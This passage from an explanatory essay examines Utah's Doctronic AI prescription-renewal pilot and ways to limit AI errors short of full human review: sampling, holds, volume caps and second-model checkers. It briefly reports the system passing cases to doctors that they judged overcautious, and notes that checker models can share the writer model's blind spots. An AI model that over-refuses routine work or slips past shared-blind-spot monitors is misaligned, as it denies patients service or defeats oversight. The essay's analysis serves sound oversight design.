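After five months, Doctronic's system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The system passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) called the results "very reasonable".

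These results are encouraging, but the record isn't clean, so the 1.2% limit doesn't apply. If a group of 250 renewals contained seven that both doctors questioned, and all seven were faults, the true fault rate could be as high as about 5%. However, a request for more information doesn't prove there was a fault. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements in the first months between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale of medical risk, according to the state office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

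The second opinions included in the 97% figure could also only raise it, because a second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. If second doctors had also looked at the approved renewals, they might have questioned some of those. Even at 97%, Doctronic would miss Legion's target of over 98%. The original Doctronic agreement lists how often doctors agree with the system as a benchmark but doesn't set a figure.

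State officials told the medical board that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides. This comparison is fair for matters of judgement, but if two careful doctors disagree about one renewal in ten, agreement rates can't show whether the system makes a serious mistake in one in a hundred. Finding that out requires checking what happened to the patients.

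A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains what Surescripts may leave out. A hospital may have stopped a medicine last week while the prescription still looks active, or a blood test may show that the patient's kidneys are failing. Unless the patient mentions it, neither the system nor the doctor will know. Doctors will catch almost none of these faults, so no number of approvals can put a useful upper limit on how common they are.

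The memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage, rather than require, access to the patient's full health record. It argued that the list of medicines already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring, and that a strict requirement would shut out patients without a regular doctor. It also proposed removing the heart medicine flecainide from the list, which the state has since done, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before every renewal. Those questions should help because they add information the record lacks.

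By about three months after the launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a doctor had approved every prescription up to then, so this is only weak evidence of how the system would perform without a reviewer.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now passes to doctors. That may well help patients, but it would change the system the doctors had reviewed. The health policy scholar Michelle Mello has warned more generally that vendors may alter a tool after approval with less scrutiny than it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The count of reviewed decisions should restart after tuning, at least for the kinds of cases the system used to pass to doctors.

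Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the programme. The state refused, pointing out that doctors still approved every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answers the concern about patients in the first phase, but the board was also worried about later phases. The American College of Physicians opposes moving to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. Doctronic's own doctors produced the early figures, but the state has begun an outside evaluation.

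In August 2026, the programme was still in its first phase. Its initial term ran until October, and any extension requires a new decision by the state.

### Substitutes for reading everything

For a company that can't justify reading every draft, the simplest compromise is to review high-stakes mail and release the rest automatically. Suppose that of 1,000 emails to the shop, 800 are about deliveries, with a loss of $50 per fault, and 200 are about safety, with a loss of $5,000 per fault. Reading all of them costs $1,000 and saves about $6,930. Reading only the safety questions costs $200 and saves about $6,670, which leaves the shop about $530 better off than if it read all 1,000. The software has to recognise safety questions, but it can overlook about 16 of the 200 before the shop would do better to read everything.

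Checking only a sample of replies takes less work but finds errors more slowly. If the shop checks a share s of its replies after sending them, it will send an average of 1/(s × c) copies of a repeated error before anyone notices. With a 10% sample and a catch rate c of one third, 30 customers would receive the error. At 100 questions about seals a month, the shop would send the false reassurance for about nine days. Sampling is much better suited to wrong delivery dates than to advice that could scald somebody. The sample should also be random, because an employee who picks replies that look odd will miss errors in fluent ones.

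Delaying replies helps only if the time is used to look for problems. The shop could hold every reply for an hour while software counts how many drafts deal with the same subject. If fifteen customers ask about a subject that normally comes up once a day, the software can keep holding those drafts until an employee reviews them. Such a count might have revealed the run of complaints about logouts at Cursor.

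Limits on volume and recipients cap the damage from errors, though they don't make any single message more accurate. If the system may send at most 20 unreviewed replies a day on any one subject, an error that goes unnoticed for a week reaches no more than 140 people. Utah uses similar limits. A renewal lasts at most 90 days, and a patient can get only a few before seeing a clinician, so a mistaken renewal can't continue for years.

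A second model can check each draft for perhaps a cent. At that price, a checker that caught only one fault in 20 would pay for itself even in the $50 example, where a human reviewer does not, provided that staff didn't spend too much time on false alarms. Doctronic's agreement includes such a check on all conversations with patients.

The model that checks a reply may miss the same mistakes that the model writing it makes. The Stanford checker found 59 of the 102 errors a physician had marked in replies to patients. At that rate, a second model would cut a fault rate of 2% to about 0.84%. But if it missed half of the faults because both models make the same mistakes, and found the others at the same rate, 1.42% would remain. The three systems in the Mayo Clinic comparison shared one such mistake, though we can't tell from a single case how often that happens.

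A checker from another company may reduce this overlap, but it won't help when the fault is in the records. Two unrelated models that both lack the safety sheet can approve the same false reassurance. A checker is more useful if it has a different source of information. For example, Doctronic compares the patient's bottle with the Surescripts record, so a wrong dose would have to appear in both places to get through.

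### How much autonomy to allow

Some people think measured error alone should decide when review stops, because once a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people who do the job now, requiring a human reviewer costs money and may cause deaths. Oskowitz has called Doctronic's system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", a claim that five months of agreement rates can't support. The Utah memorandum makes the case more carefully, pointing out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can already extend some prescriptions using only the dispensing history. A regulator who compares the AI with an ideal doctor will therefore reject systems that are better than the care patients actually get.

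The memorandum also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. This is a strong argument for making renewals easier, but a much weaker one for removing review. Patients in the first phase already get the easier process, and a doctor checks the result. Dropping that check would save only the time it takes. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, and some of that is due to the price of the medicine.

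Even if the AI alone makes fewer errors than the doctor alone, the AI with a reviewer may make fewer than either, so the company has to measure all three.

The evidence must also come from the right task. When the Utah programme began, the main published evidence for Doctronic was a study by its own scientists, in which its diagnoses matched doctors' in about 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the physician Eric Bressman argued that Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before the launch. He was right that this data was needed, although the first phase was a reasonably safe way to collect it.

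Others would grade autonomy by what a system can do. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, present Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which two of them developed at the government's technology agency. An organisation lists the actions its agent can take, links each to specific risks, and adopts controls for those risks. Agents with few capabilities need fewer controls. The listed capabilities include carrying out business transactions and "official communication", which means sending messages on the organisation's behalf without human oversight.

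One advantage of this approach is that a company can apply it before it has any data. The shop's system, for example, would need stronger controls once it could grant refunds as well as answer questions. But the categories are broad. Replies about a delivery date and about a worn seal are both official communication, so the company still has to consider the subject of each message, which it can do in the framework's step of adapting the risks to the use case. Khoo and colleagues also accept that considerable risk may remain after an organisation has adopted several controls.

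Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues take the most restrictive position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and they oppose developing agents that can write and run their own code without human-set limits. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

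A ban on fully autonomous agents would not affect most automated email, since a system that can only look up orders and send replies is far from fully autonomous. For such narrow work, measured error is the better guide, provided the company counts each type of message separately and includes outsiders' losses. The argument against full autonomy is much stronger for agents that can invent new ways to reach a goal, because a clean record covers only the kinds of action people have checked, and these agents can always take a kind that nobody has checked.
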